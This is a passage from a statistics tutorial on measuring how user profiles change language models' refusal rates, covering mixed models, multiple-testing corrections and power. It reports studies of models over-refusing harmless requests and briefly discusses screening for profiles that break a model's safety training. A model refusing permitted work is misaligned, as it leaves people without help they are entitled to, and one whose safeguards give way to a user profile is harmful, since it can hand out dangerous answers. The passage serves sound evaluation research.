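The outcomes in these simulations were continuous measurements, so the exact rates would differ for refusals, but the reason for the increase is the same. Including the slope reduced power only slightly. With four observations per condition, the model with the slope detected real differences 47% of the time, compared with 50% for the model without it, after adjusting for the difference in false positives.

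Many evaluations still use random intercepts alone. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes a safety benchmark, tested whether results change with how users access a model and with web search. Its statistical models had a random intercept for each prompt but no random slopes. If web search affects results more for some prompts than for others, the p-values for its average effect may be too small to support a claim about prompts in general.

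### From log-odds to percentage points

The same shift in log-odds can be a large or a negligible change in the refusal rate. This table shows the effect of a shift of 0.2:

| Starting rate | New rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 34.4% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 |

For small shifts in log-odds, the change in refusal probability p is roughly the shift multiplied by p(1 − p). When refusals are rare, a large odds ratio can therefore correspond to a small change in the refusal rate. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) modelled how refusals by Claude and ChatGPT depend on the relationship and behaviour described in a prompt. Changing the relationship multiplied the odds of refusal by 37 for Claude and by 5 for ChatGPT. The intercepts were −6.69 for Claude and −4.75 for ChatGPT, so in the study's reference case Claude's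 refusal rate rose from 0.1% to 4.4% and ChatGPT's from 0.9% to 4.4%. These increases of 4.3 and 3.5 percentage points are much closer to each other than the odds ratios are.

Random intercepts complicate the conversion because β₁ then describes the change for a single prompt rather than for the average over all prompts. If a prompt has refusal probability p₀ without the profile and p₁ with it, the chance of a refusal only with the profile is (1 − p₀)p₁, and the chance of a refusal only without it is p₀(1 − p₁). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio for that prompt. If this odds ratio is the same for every prompt, its estimate from the 36 and 20 discordant pairs in the invented study is 36/20 = 1.8. The estimate of β₁ is then ln(1.8) = 0.59, compared with 0.18 in the model without random intercepts.

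A model with a β₁ of 0.59 reproduces refusal rates of 30% and 34% only if the prompts' random intercepts have a standard deviation of about 4.9. About 70% of prompts would then have a refusal probability below 10% or above 90%. A β₁ of 0.59 is an odds ratio of 1.8, which raises a probability of 50% by 14 points but raises 1% by only 0.8 points and 99% by 0.4. The average increase across all prompts is four points.

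Two shortcuts give the wrong answer here. Adding 0.59 to the log-odds of the overall 30% rate would predict a rate of 44% with the profile. Setting the random intercept to zero describes the median prompt, whose refusal probability rises from about 6% to 10%. The correct method is to average predicted differences:

1. For each combination of request and biography, calculate the predicted probability of refusal with x = 0 and with x = 1.
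2. Subtract the first probability from the second.
3. Average these differences over all combinations.
4. Repeat the calculation for several thousand sets of parameter values that are plausible given the data, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the interval.

To make a claim about new requests and biographies, the researcher draws new random effects from the fitted bell curves instead of using those of the tested items.

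The choice of scale also affects claims about which requests are most sensitive to a profile. Even if β₁ is the same for every request, the profile changes refusal rates by more percentage points for borderline requests than for requests that are almost always or almost never refused. A paper that reports a stronger effect for some requests should specify the scale.

### Partial pooling

A multilevel model estimates the effect of one particular biography as a compromise between the effect seen in that biography's own responses and the average effect across all biographies. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Using only that biography's responses would discard evidence from the others about the likely size of the effect, and assigning every biography the average effect would hide any real differences between them.

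If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate from one biography's own data has a standard error of s, the compromise is approximately

pooled estimate = average effect + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (own estimate − average effect)

Suppose the average effect is 4 points, τ is 2 points, and one biography shows an effect of 10 points. With 400 prompts and a standard error of 1.86, the weight on that biography's own data is 4/(4 + 3.46) = 0.54, so the pooled estimate is 7.2 points. With 40 prompts, the standard error is about 5.9 and the pooled estimate is 4.6 points. Pulling the estimate toward the average makes sense because the largest of ten observed effects is probably large partly by luck. Some researchers use partial pooling instead of corrections for testing many profiles.

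Pooling also solves a problem with requests that a model always or never refuses. If a model refuses a request in eight of eight responses, the log-odds estimated from that request alone are infinite, and software may return an enormous coefficient that means little. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of how personas affect refusals of harmless requests, used a logistic regression that penalizes extreme coefficients, but still reports coefficients of −19.34 for two Qwen models relative to a Llama model. Taken literally, a coefficient of that size divides the odds of refusal by about 250 million. The Qwen models probably refused almost nothing, which the data can show even though they can't measure a ratio that large.

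When a request gets eight refusals in eight responses, a random intercept keeps its estimated log-odds finite, because the model assumes the intercepts follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values unlikely. If the average log-odds are −0.85 and the random intercepts have a standard deviation of 2, the most probable refusal rate for that request is 90%. With a standard deviation of 1 it is 75%, and with 4 it is 97%. A study with 100 requests can estimate this standard deviation fairly well.

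A Bayesian multilevel model also puts prior distributions on the averages and standard deviations. A prior that makes very large condition effects unlikely can keep the estimate of β₁ finite, for example when a language model refuses every request that includes a profile.

### When the data cannot support the model

A model with many random effects may be too complicated for the data. The software may then fail to converge, meaning it does not settle on a best set of values. It may also return a singular fit, often with one standard deviation estimated as exactly zero. A small study can easily produce a zero by chance, so a zero does not show that the effect is the same everywhere.

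*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) illustrates the problem. It fitted mixed logistic models to labels such as whether a response expressed empathy. Two of the labels applied to almost every response, and for these the estimated variance between the statements sent to the LLMs was 0.00. The paper reports these estimates but draws no conclusions from them.

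In *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), Bates, Kliegl and colleagues argue that a model that fails to converge is usually too complex for the data, and that weak priors do not fix this. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015), Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues add that the full model recommended by Barr and colleagues can lose considerable power when some of the variances are very small. Matuschek and colleagues would use the data to help decide which random effects to keep.

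This advice is risky if it leads a team to drop the slope for the effect it is testing. In another of Barr's simulations, with three factors and 16 observations per condition, a model that lacked only this slope had a false positive rate of 24%, compared with 20% for a model with no slopes and 6% for a model with only this slope. A refusal study that needs a simpler model should therefore drop the correlations between intercepts and slopes first, and keep the slopes for the condition. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over several sessions, included the random slope for session only where the model converged. Its tests of change over time may therefore be better protected against false positives for some outcomes than for others.

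With only one response per prompt and condition, no software can reliably fit a model with a random intercept and a random slope for each prompt. The paired data reduce to a two-by-two table, which has three free numbers once the total is fixed, but the model has five unknowns: β₀, β₁, two standard deviations and a correlation. The team needs several responses per prompt in each condition, or several prompts per request if the slope varies by request instead.

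A small number of profiles causes a similar problem. If five profile effects have an observed standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.4 to 11.5 points, even with no other noise. With three profiles, it runs from 2.1 to 25 points. The software will still report an estimate when the data hardly constrain the true value.

The prior on the standard deviation then has a large influence on the result. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds for several of its standard deviations. For prompts with a refusal rate near 30%, that scale is about 2 percentage points, and the prior gives only about a 6% probability to a standard deviation of 4 points or more. If profiles varied that much, a study with five of them could produce an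 interval that is too narrow. A team with few profiles should refit the model with wider and narrower priors and report how much the interval changes. If the conclusion depends on the prior, the study needs more profiles.

### Clustered errors and generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) fit a logistic model without random effects. The researcher chooses a working correlation, which is a guess at how responses in the same cluster resemble each other. The method uses this guess to weight the responses, then calculates clustered standard errors, which are valid with many clusters even if the guess was wrong. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026) used GEE to group repeated attempts at the same problem.

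In the invented study, GEE gives a β₁ of 0.18, the change in log-odds for the refusal rate over all prompts. The model with random intercepts gives 0.59, the change in log-odds for an individual prompt. Both estimates are valid and correspond to an average increase of four percentage points.

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates with clustered errors | Average change in the refusal rate, in percentage points | Many independent clusters |
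| GEE | Change in the log-odds of the average refusal rate | Many independent clusters and a suitable equation for the average rate |
| Multilevel logistic model | Change in the log-odds for a given request and profile, and how much it varies | Bell-shaped random effects, with the right ones included |

GEE and clustered errors both require the researcher to choose the right clusters. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The 95% interval for this odds ratio ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when they clustered by prompt, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when they used GEE clustered by model. On the log-odds scale, the standard error clustered by model is about 3.6 times the one clustered by prompt.

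Weidener and colleagues justify clustering by prompt, without a full mixed model, by citing an intraclass correlation for prompts of only about 0.02. But they compare providers, so assignment is clustered by model, just as it is clustered by profile in a comparison of user groups. The wider interval is therefore better for a claim about providers in general, though it may still be too narrow because it relies on only four models from Anthropic.

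Clustered errors are a simpler way to estimate an average difference in a study with dozens of requests and profiles, and they depend on fewer assumptions. A multilevel model is worth the extra work when the team also wants to know how much the effect varies, to estimate it for particular profiles or to predict it for new ones. Standard GEE software handles only one kind of cluster, so it does not suit a design that crosses requests with profiles.

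### Three frameworks for evaluating language models

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in the full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For accuracy on similar questions, a mixed logistic model gave about the same estimates as simple averages but with narrower intervals. NIST attributes this gain to the mixed model's additional assumptions and says that it depends on the mixed model being well specified.

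The mixed model also separated differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and the other on logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between table questions. A mixed model could separate these two sources of variation in refusals too. It is less certain to give narrower intervals for refusals, because refusal probabilities may bunch near 0% and 100% more than a normal distribution of log-odds allows. Keller and colleagues also studied accuracy rather than the difference between two conditions, and estimating that difference would need random slopes.

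Luettgau and colleagues apply Bayesian multilevel models to three cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. That estimate is better if the domains should count equally, which is a choice about what to measure. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, the multilevel model and ordinary t-tests found similar differences.

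The third case is the most relevant to refusals. Four models made a total of 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, in which each task's success probability comes from a Beta distribution that can bunch near 0% and 100%, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. Refusals often follow the same pattern, so a team with repeated responses should compare these two statistical models. It should not adopt the framework's rule of judging differences by whether two intervals overlap, because that rule can miss a significant difference, as it would with the rates of 30% and 37% in the unpaired comparison.

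Messing's comparison of language-model judges with prompt wording used data from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 categories of hazard. Four models responded to 36 prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 items. Three judges then labelled each response as safe or unsafe under several wordings of their instructions. A linear mixed model divided the variance of the average safety score as follows:

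| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Disagreements between judges about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |

Every other source contributed less than 5%. In the safety data and a second application on political ideology, naive standard errors, which ignore the choice of judges and instructions, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Part of this gap arises because the corrected errors allow for judges outside the panel, which Messing acknowledges makes them too large for a claim about a fixed panel.

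These numbers provide little evidence about how much refusal rates vary. The outcome was safety, the analysis excluded the few refusals, and the prompt wording that had so little effect was in the judges' instructions, not the users' requests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Refusals may fall between safety ratings and MMLU, because they are often easier to label than safety. In *RefusalBench*, a simple search for refusal phrases agreed with the majority of three judges on whether a response was a refusal in 97% of 150 cases.

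Comparing two conditions also cancels much of the judges' error, because a judge who labels too many responses as refusals under both conditions raises both rates. The error that remains comes from judges who treat the two conditions differently. For instance, if a profile makes the model apologize more before it answers, one judge may count the apologies as refusals and another may not. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include judges in the same regression as the comparison of interest. A refusal study can do this by having several judges label the same responses from both conditions and adding a term that lets the condition effect differ between judges.

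## How should results be corrected when many profiles are tested?

Suppose a team compares 15 user profiles with the no-profile condition at the 5% level, and none of the profiles has any effect. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 15 are non-significant is 0.95^15, or 46%, so the team has a 54% chance of at least one false positive. This probability is the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests. If the team then publishes only the significant result, readers cannot tell that it came from one of 15 tests.

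### Which tests belong to one family?

Studies often cross profiles with models and request categories. Crossing 15 profiles with four models and five categories gives 300 tests, which would produce about 15 false positives if no profile had any effect. Correcting for all 300 reduces power. For a comparison with a standard error of 1.86 points, as in the invented study, it raises the gap needed for significance from 3.6 points to 7.0.

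Howard, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials with a shared control group*, define a family by the claim that its tests support. Two doses of one drug form a family if success at either dose would count in favour of the drug. Two unrelated drugs tested against the same placebo group do not. Applied to refusals, the rule gives families of very different sizes:

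| Claim | Tests in the family |
|---|---|
| This profile, named in advance, changes refusals on this model | 1 |
| This profile changes refusals in at least one category on this model | 5 |
| At least one of these profiles changes refusals on this model | 15 |
| At least one profile changes refusals somewhere | 300 |

A claim that a profile changes refusals on all four models needs no correction if the team requires all four tests to be significant. If the claim is false, the profile has no effect on at least one model, and the test on that model comes out significant at most 5% of the time.

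Medical statisticians disagree about whether trials with several treatments need a correction (Wason, 2014). *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) argues that such trials do not always need one. For refusal studies, treating each profile as a separate claim is reasonable only if the team fixes its claims in advance and reports every result. If the team waits to see which of the 15 profiles is significant and puts that one in the title, the correction should cover all 15, because any of them could have become the claim.

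The family also includes tests that the team ran but left out of the paper. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, and Chandrahas corrected for all of them. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Only overall scores were public, so the tests were unpaired, and paired tests might have separated more of the models. Kotawala declares each family before looking at the p-values, which prevents a team from choosing whichever family gives the better result.

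### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose the 15 tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.033, plus ten above 0.05. Without correction, five profiles are significant.

The Bonferroni correction treats a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which here is 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the chances for each test, 15 × 0.0033 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

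Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on it:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13 and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and declare only the earlier ones significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient procedure:

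1. Sort the p-values and number them from 1 to 15.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/15.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
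| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| **Results kept** | | **1** | **1** | **4** |

With Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, a p-value that exceeds its own limit still counts as significant if a larger p-value is within its limit. If the third p-value had been 0.011, the team would still have kept it because the fourth is within its limit.

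Holm's limits rise at each step, but the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. If m of the profiles have no effect, the chance that at least one of their p-values is at or below 0.05/m is at most 5%. If all m p-values are above 0.05/m, the procedure can't produce a false positive. If it reaches the smallest of them, all m are still in the list, so the limit is at most 0.05/m and the procedure stops. This argument doesn't require independence either.

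Holm's procedure never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, and it helps most when several effects are large. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are zero, two are three standard errors in size, and four are six standard errors. Bonferroni's procedure detects both of the three-standard-error effects 44% of the time, and Holm's detects both 57% of the time. Bonferroni's remains useful for confidence intervals, because Holm's can't make them narrower.

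The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. If no profile has an effect, the two rates are equal, because every significant result is false. If some profiles do have effects, the false discovery rate is the same or lower, so controlling it can allow more discoveries. In the original paper's example, a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 outcomes, the p-value for deaths was 0.0095. Three other outcomes were significant with the Bonferroni correction, and deaths was also significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

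The 5% is an average over repeated studies, not the chance that each of the four profiles is a false positive. The evidence is weaker for the profile with a p-value of 0.012 than for the one with 0.001. Whether a profile is significant also depends on which other profiles are in the family. If the team added 15 profiles with explicit instructions to refuse everything, their tiny p-values would take the first 15 ranks. The p-value of 0.033 would move to rank 20 of 30, where the limit is 0.0333, and become significant. Profiles with obvious effects therefore belong in a separate family.

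### When all profiles share one baseline

The 54% figure is for independent tests, but a team usually compares every profile with the same no-profile responses, so an error in that baseline shifts all 15 estimated effects together. Using the same prompts for every profile also makes the estimates move together, because some sets of prompts are more sensitive to profiles in general.

With one response per prompt and condition, the correlation between two profiles' estimated effects is

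correlation = (β² + σ₁²) / (β² + γ² + σ₁² + σ₂²)

The two estimates share the variance between prompts (β²) and the noise without a profile (σ₁²), but not the interaction (γ²) or the noise with a profile (σ₂²). With the values from the earlier illustration, their correlation is 0.068/0.138, or 0.49. This is close to the 0.5 that Howard and colleagues give for a trial with equal groups and a shared control.

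A shared baseline makes it less likely that a study has any false positives but more likely that it has several. Howard and colleagues calculated that, with two comparisons, sharing a baseline lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 9.8% to 9.1% but raises the chance of two from 0.25% to 0.93%. With 15 profiles and a correlation of 0.5 between comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 54% to 36%, while the chance of five or more rises from 0.06% to about 3%. A baseline that is unusually high or low by chance can therefore produce five significant profiles out of 15, a result that would be very unlikely by chance if the tests were independent.

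Dunnett's test, published in 1955, uses this correlation to set a less strict cutoff than Bonferroni's. The cutoff is based on how far from zero the largest of the 15 correlated test statistics would fall by chance. For a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.83 standard errors instead of 2.94, or a p-value of 0.0047 instead of 0.0033. The team would keep two of the profiles in the list instead of one.

A permutation test can achieve the same without a formula for the correlation. For each request, the researcher calculates the net change in refusals under each of the 15 profiles. The computer then repeats these steps several thousand times:

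1. Choose about half of the requests at random and reverse the signs of all 15 net changes for each of them.
2. Recalculate the 15 test statistics.
3. Record the one furthest from zero.

A profile's corrected p-value is the share of repetitions in which the recorded maximum is at least as far from zero as that profile's real statistic. Reversing all 15 signs together preserves the correlation between profiles, and keeping each request's wordings together accounts for clustering. The test is approximate with several profiles, so it needs dozens of requests.

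Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, extended it to some forms of positive dependence, including comparisons of many treatments with a single control. For two-sided tests like these, support for the procedure comes mainly from simulations. A stricter version works under any dependence, but for 15 tests it divides every limit by 3.3, so only the smallest p-value would pass.

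None of these corrections removes the error in a bad baseline. In Howard and colleagues' example, Holm's procedure still leaves a 0.77% chance that both results are false, three times the chance for separate trials without correction. Collecting more no-profile responses is again a better remedy. Ten per prompt would lower the correlation in the illustration from 0.49 to 0.25.

### Testing for any difference at all

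A team may want to know whether profiles matter before asking which ones do. Cochran's Q, which dates from 1950, extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. Let k be the number of conditions, C the number of refusals in a condition, R the number of conditions under which the model refuses a particular prompt, and T the total number of refusals. Then

Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − T²) / (kT − ΣR²)

The first sum runs over conditions and the second over prompts. If the conditions make no difference, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Prompts that the model refuses under every condition, or under none, add nothing to the denominator, just as concordant pairs drop out of McNemar's test. With two conditions, Q equals McNemar's statistic.

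Suppose the invented study adds a second profile, which gets 124 refusals, compared with 120 without a profile and 136 with the original one. On 80 of the 400 prompts, the model refuses in some conditions but not others. Cochran's Q is then 832/160 = 5.2 with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The original profile's effect was significant when tested alone (p = 0.03), but the joint test does not provide clear evidence of any difference among the three conditions.

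Cochran's Q tests whether profiles have any effect if the no-profile condition is included. Without that condition, it tests only whether the profiles' effects differ, so it can't detect an effect if all 15 profiles raise the refusal rate by the same four points. The standard test treats prompts as independent, so a team with several wordings per request should instead shuffle the condition labels within each request, applying the same shuffle to all its wordings, and compare the observed Q with the Q values from the shuffled data.

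An overall test works best when many profiles have small effects. If each of 15 independent tests had a true effect of one standard error, an overall chi-square test would be significant about 67% of the time, while at least one profile would be significant after Bonferroni correction only 33% of the time. If a single profile had an effect of 3.5 standard errors and the rest had none, the overall test would be significant 56% of the time, and that profile would be significant after Bonferroni correction 71% of the time.

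A significant overall test doesn't justify testing each profile at an uncorrected 5% level. One profile with a large effect would make the overall test significant almost every time, and the other 14 would then have a 51% chance of at least one false positive if their tests were independent.

### Shrinkage instead of correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that classical corrections control the wrong thing, the chance of a false positive when effects are exactly zero, because effects in social science almost never are. They worry instead about getting the direction of an effect wrong (a Type S error) or its size badly wrong (a Type M error). They recommend a multilevel model, which pulls the estimates toward each other (partial pooling), whereas classical corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the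 intervals.

If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and each estimate has an independent standard error s, partial pooling multiplies the z-score of a comparison between two profiles by 1/√(1 + s²/τ²). A z-score of 2.5 becomes 1.8 when τ equals s, and 0.6 when τ is a quarter of s. The adjustment is strongest when the profiles differ little, which is when most apparent differences are noise.

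Gelman and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The schools' standard errors ranged from 9 to 18 points, and each simulation compared all 28 pairs.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Method | Comparisons significant | Of these, correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel | 0.5% | 89% |
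| 10 points | Uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of the uncorrected analyses and 5% of the multilevel ones. When true differences are large, the multilevel model can be less strict than a correction. For example, it supported more confident comparisons of US states' average mathematics scores than a false discovery rate procedure did.

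The argument that effects are never exactly zero applies well to profiles, because adding any text to the context changes the language model's probabilities at least slightly. But the simulations drew the true effects from a bell curve, as the multilevel model assumes. Suppose instead that 14 profiles have no effect and one raises refusals by 10 points. The standard deviation of the effects is then about 2.5 points, and with a standard error of 1.86 points the multilevel model would typically estimate the exceptional profile's effect at about 7 points. A team looking for the rare profile that breaks a model's safety training has reason to worry about this underestimate.

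Partial pooling also requires exchangeability, meaning that nobody could say beforehand which effects should be larger. Fourteen ordinary biographies may meet this condition, but a profile that describes the user as an authorised weapons researcher does not, so it needs a separate term in the model. Gelman and colleagues would not treat the 120 combinations of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups as exchangeable, and they say that such crossed structures need further work. The same applies to 300 combinations of profile, model and category. The multilevel model must also include the shared no-profile responses, or an error in the baseline will appear as an average effect of profiles.

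Unlike Holm's procedure, a multilevel model doesn't guarantee a limit on false positives when its assumptions are wrong. A corrected test is therefore easier to defend for a public claim about one named profile.

### Why the most extreme profile overstates its effect

Suppose a profile raises the true refusal rate by 2 points and the standard error is 1.86 points. Only estimates at least 3.6 points from zero are significant, so every significant estimate exaggerates the effect. Their average size is 4.7 points, or 2.3 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this factor the exaggeration ratio. Corrections for multiple testing increase it. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests raises the smallest significant estimate to 5.5 points and the average to 6.2.

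Picking the largest estimate has the same effect, even without a significance test. Suppose each of the 15 profiles raises the refusal rate by 2 points on average. In the earlier illustration, the noise that profiles don't share has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The highest of 15 draws from a bell curve is typically about 1.74 standard deviations above the average, so the top profile would appear to raise refusals by 4.3 points. With 100 prompts instead of 400, the apparent increase would be 6.6 points.

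Gelman and colleagues describe a published study of American parents, which reported that 52% of the babies of "very attractive" people were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of about 0.015. They count 20 comparisons that the data allowed. Differences in sex ratios are typically below one percentage point, and a Bayesian analysis that took this into account put the difference well under one point, with only a 58% probability that it was positive.

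The team can check its most extreme profiles directly by writing or sampling new prompts of the same kind and running them with and without those profiles. Selection doesn't inflate the new estimates, because the choice of profiles didn't depend on the new data. The new estimates will usually be smaller than the originals, and the team should report them separately, because averaging the two would bring back part of the exaggeration.

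The no-profile responses also need to be new, since an unlucky baseline may have made the profile look extreme. The prompts need to be new too. New responses to the old prompts replace the randomness in the responses, but the profile may have stood out because of which prompts happened to be chosen.

### Matching the error rate to the purpose

For screening, controlling the false discovery rate is usually the right choice. Benjamini and Hochberg compare screening to testing chemicals for drug development, where researchers want many candidates but too many false leads would burden the next phase. A team that can do more follow-up testing could allow a false discovery rate of 10%, which would also admit the profile with a p-value of 0.033. It could then test the five selected profiles on fresh prompts with Holm's procedure, starting from a limit of 0.05/5 = 0.01 instead of 0.05/15.

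Researchers who claim that one particular profile weakens safety, for example by making a model answer requests for help with weapons, need to control the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg themselves consider this stricter control important when researchers choose a single treatment from those that beat the standard one. A team with only one data set should use Holm's procedure, Dunnett's test or the permutation maximum. A single uncorrected test on fresh prompts is more convincing if the team names the profile before running the test.

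All these corrections reduce false alarms but miss more real effects. When a developer checks its own model before release, missing a profile that gets the model to give dangerous answers may be much worse than having to generate a few hundred extra responses. In that case, the developer can reasonably retest every profile with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, or even below 0.20, on fresh prompts and apply the correction only to the new results.

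## How many prompts, responses and profiles detect a difference of a few points?

A retest on fresh prompts is of little use if it has too few of them. The invented study had 400 prompts and a standard error of 1.86 points. If the profile's true effect is exactly four points, a study of that size has only a 58% chance of yielding a significant difference. Researchers can calculate this probability, called power, before collecting data and choose the number of prompts accordingly.

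### The required number of prompts

Let δ be the smallest true difference that the team wants to detect, N the number of prompts, and σ² the variance of the difference scores of +1, 0 and −1. The standard error is then σ/√N, and a positive difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Over many repetitions of the study, the observed differences follow a bell curve centred on δ, and 80% of them are larger than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. Power is therefore 80% when that point coincides with the cutoff:

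δ − 0.84σ/√N = 1.96σ/√N

Collecting the terms gives the minimum detectable difference for a given number of prompts:

δ = 2.80 × σ/√N

Squaring and rearranging gives the number of prompts for a given difference:

N = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

For 90% power, 10.5 replaces 7.85. If D is the share of discordant pairs, σ² equals D − δ². Kotawala, who uses the same formula to compare language models, credits it to Connor (1987). It gives these numbers of prompts for 80% power:

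| True difference | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 306 | 620 |
| 3 points | 430 | 864 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |

In the invented study, 14% of the pairs were discordant and σ² was 0.138. Its minimum detectable difference was 5.2 points, and it would have needed about 680 prompts to detect a difference of four points with 80% power.

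Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points. For each pair, Kotawala calculated N, drew 1,000 random samples of N questions from the real results, and ran McNemar's test on each. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. With 20% fewer questions, it did so in 69% to 72%.

The team has to estimate D in advance, usually from a pilot study. A pilot with 10 discordant pairs among 100 prompts is compatible with a true share anywhere from 5.5% to 17.4%. Detecting a three-point difference could therefore require anywhere from about 470 to 1,510 prompts, so planning for the upper part of that range is safer. The team should set δ by deciding what difference would be large enough to matter, not by using the difference found in the pilot. A small pilot can easily show a difference of eight points when the true difference is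 three, and a study designed to detect eight points would probably miss it.

Miller's version of the formula for K responses per prompt replaces σ² with ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K, the variance from the section on pairing. In an example without response noise, Miller finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. Correcting ω² to 1/12, as before, lowers the number of questions needed from 969 to about 730.

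### The same three points under other designs

The figure of 864 prompts for three points assumes paired data, one independent request per prompt and a single test. Changing any of these assumptions makes a large difference:

| Design | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, 10% discordant | 864 |
| Paired, with a Bonferroni correction for 15 profiles | 1,570 |
| Paired, with a design effect of 2.2 | 1,900 |
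| Paired, with both | 3,460 |
| Unpaired, 30% against 33% | 3,760 per condition |

For an unpaired study, the same formula uses σ² = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.431. That study would need 7,520 responses in total, compared with 1,728 for the paired one. Small unpaired studies have very little power to detect such differences. *Proportion tests*, a set of worked examples from the University of Virginia's StatLab, gives a power of 28% for rates of 30% and 25% with 300 people in each group.

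Pairing helps this much only because 10% discordance at these rates implies a correlation of 0.77 between the conditions. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired study would need about 1,880 prompts. Kotawala's median saving from pairing, a factor of 2.15, would reduce the requirement to about 1,750 prompts. The middle half of the 40 comparisons had savings by factors of 1.60 to 2.75.

The Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.94 standard errors, which raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 14.3. The design effect of 2.2 assumes four wordings per request and an intraclass correlation of 0.4, so the 1,900 prompts would be 475 requests, each worded four ways. A team that could write 864 separate requests would need fewer than half as many responses.

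### Adapting a calculator for unpaired data

Many power calculators cover only unpaired comparisons. Researchers can adapt one to paired data by multiplying the sample size it gives by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the conditions. This works if the calculator includes the variance of both conditions. If it includes only one, the resulting sample size is half what it should be.

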